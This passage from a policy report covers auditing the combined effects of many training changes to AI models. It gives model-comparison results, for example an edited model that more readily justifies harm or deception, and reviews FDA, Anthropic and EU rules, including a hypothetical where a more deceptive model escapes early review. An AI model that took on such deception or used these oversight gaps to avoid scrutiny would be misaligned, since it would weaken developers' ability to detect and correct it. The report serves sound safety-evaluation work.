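Pope and colleagues also tried three real modifications. One trained a model on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation), another edited ten facts directly in a model's weights, and the third tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the check, averaged over three runs.

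| Modification | Behavior and personality prompts (135 descriptions) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change from editing the ten facts. The automated comparison found that the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and justified harm or deception more readily. Some of the political drift is easy to explain, since one edit involved Albania's capital, but a reviewer would hardly have expected the ethical shift.

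The Harry Potter results show how much the choice of prompts matters. A reviewer who used only the behavior and personality prompts would have found no problem. The other prompts showed that the model had become worse at completing sentences about people and other named subjects. It left blanks or gave wrong facts.

The method costs about $0.09 per description, so a comparison with all 200 would cost about $18, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. For the invented set, testers could compare the baseline with the combined model and with each of the 20 single-change models for about $380. A difference that appeared only in the combined model could come from an interaction or from small effects adding up. To tell which, testers would need to measure that behavior's rate precisely in every model. They should also compare two baseline models trained with different seeds, because some differences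 may not come from the changes.

A description passes if it helps tell the two models apart, and it often combines several differences in one long statement, so some of its details can be wrong. The method samples typical answers to single prompts, so it can also miss rare failures and problems that appear only over a long conversation.

### What existing rules require

Some rules apply to each change, while others apply to the model as a whole. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned modifications to medical devices that use AI covers both.

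The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers describe how modifications affect one another, and their "cumulative impact", to show that the combination is unlikely to add unmitigated risks. Where applicable, it also recommends that they plan to test the whole device after each modification and with the planned modifications "in aggregate". The 2025 edition still recommends assessing the modifications' impact.

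This wording clearly covers combined effects, but a manufacturer could satisfy it with a written explanation that doesn't estimate any interaction. Under the guidance, a manufacturer should leave out a modification that fails its test if the manufacturer can't resolve the problem. The FDA doesn't specify which modification to drop when two pass alone but fail together, as changes 1 and 2 would.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is based on whole models. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Two events trigger an additional analysis between reports:

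- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Changes to the training pipeline don't by themselves require an early analysis, however many Anthropic combines. If 20 changes made a public model more deceptive but no more capable, the first condition wouldn't apply. The second might apply, but only if Anthropic also used the model internally and recognized the risk. Otherwise, the analysis could wait for the next regular report.

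Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims, as part of its safety argument, that the specific training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced unknown, pervasive misalignment. A separate claim relies on tests of the models' alignment.

The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models also focuses on the whole model, but a change can trigger a new assessment. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers must update their Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, "such as through further post-training". If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers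 must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The test is whether the model has changed materially, so twenty individually immaterial changes can require an update if their combined effect is material. A developer who judged each change separately might not notice this effect. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the same rules, doesn't require developers to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This could bring separate assessment back in, because a developer could argue that an old result is still appropriate if no single change since then was large.

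Developers could also account for interactions when meeting several of the code's requirements, although the code doesn't mention interactions. Their risk assessments must include a safety margin for uncertainty, which could contain an allowance for interactions. They must list foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, and a change in weight decay could be one of these. They must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as every 20 merged changes.

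### When AI agents propose the changes

AI agents can propose changes faster than people can review them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases by August 2026. That share covers much more than training code, but it gives an idea of the volume of changes.

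Among $n$ changes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. A manufacturer who tried to discuss how each change affects every other would have to cover 190 pairs for 20 changes and 19,900 for 200. Testing the combined model takes the same number of replies for 20 changes as for 200.

Agents also make experiments cheaper. An autoresearch agent that trains a small model in five minutes could test all 190 pairs among 20 changes in about 16 hours. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes, so cheaper tests can still cover a smaller share of them. Suppose a developer has the budget to test 27 of 190 pairs, or 14%. If agents produce ten times as many changes and each test costs a tenth as much, the same budget covers 270 tests, but only 1.4% of the pairs. To keep coverage at 14%, each test would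 have to cost about a hundredth as much. Models trained in five minutes are also too small to show most of the behaviors that safety reviewers care about.

Merging in batches helps more. If a developer divides 200 changes into ten batches of 20, and trains and tests a model after merging each one, the last model contains every pair of changes after only ten training runs. When a harmful interaction appears, at least one of the changes involved must be in the latest batch. Engineers can look for that change among 20 instead of 200, although any others involved may have been merged months earlier.

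AI can help with the review too. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development activities and have AI analyze them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with the principles it has published for Claude. A similar system could label each change by the rewards, data and settings it affects, then list the pairs to test. AI might do this well, since a frontier model outperformed researchers at predicting the side effects of datasets. But nobody has shown that AI can predict interactions, so it would need testing on combinations whose effects engineers have already measured.
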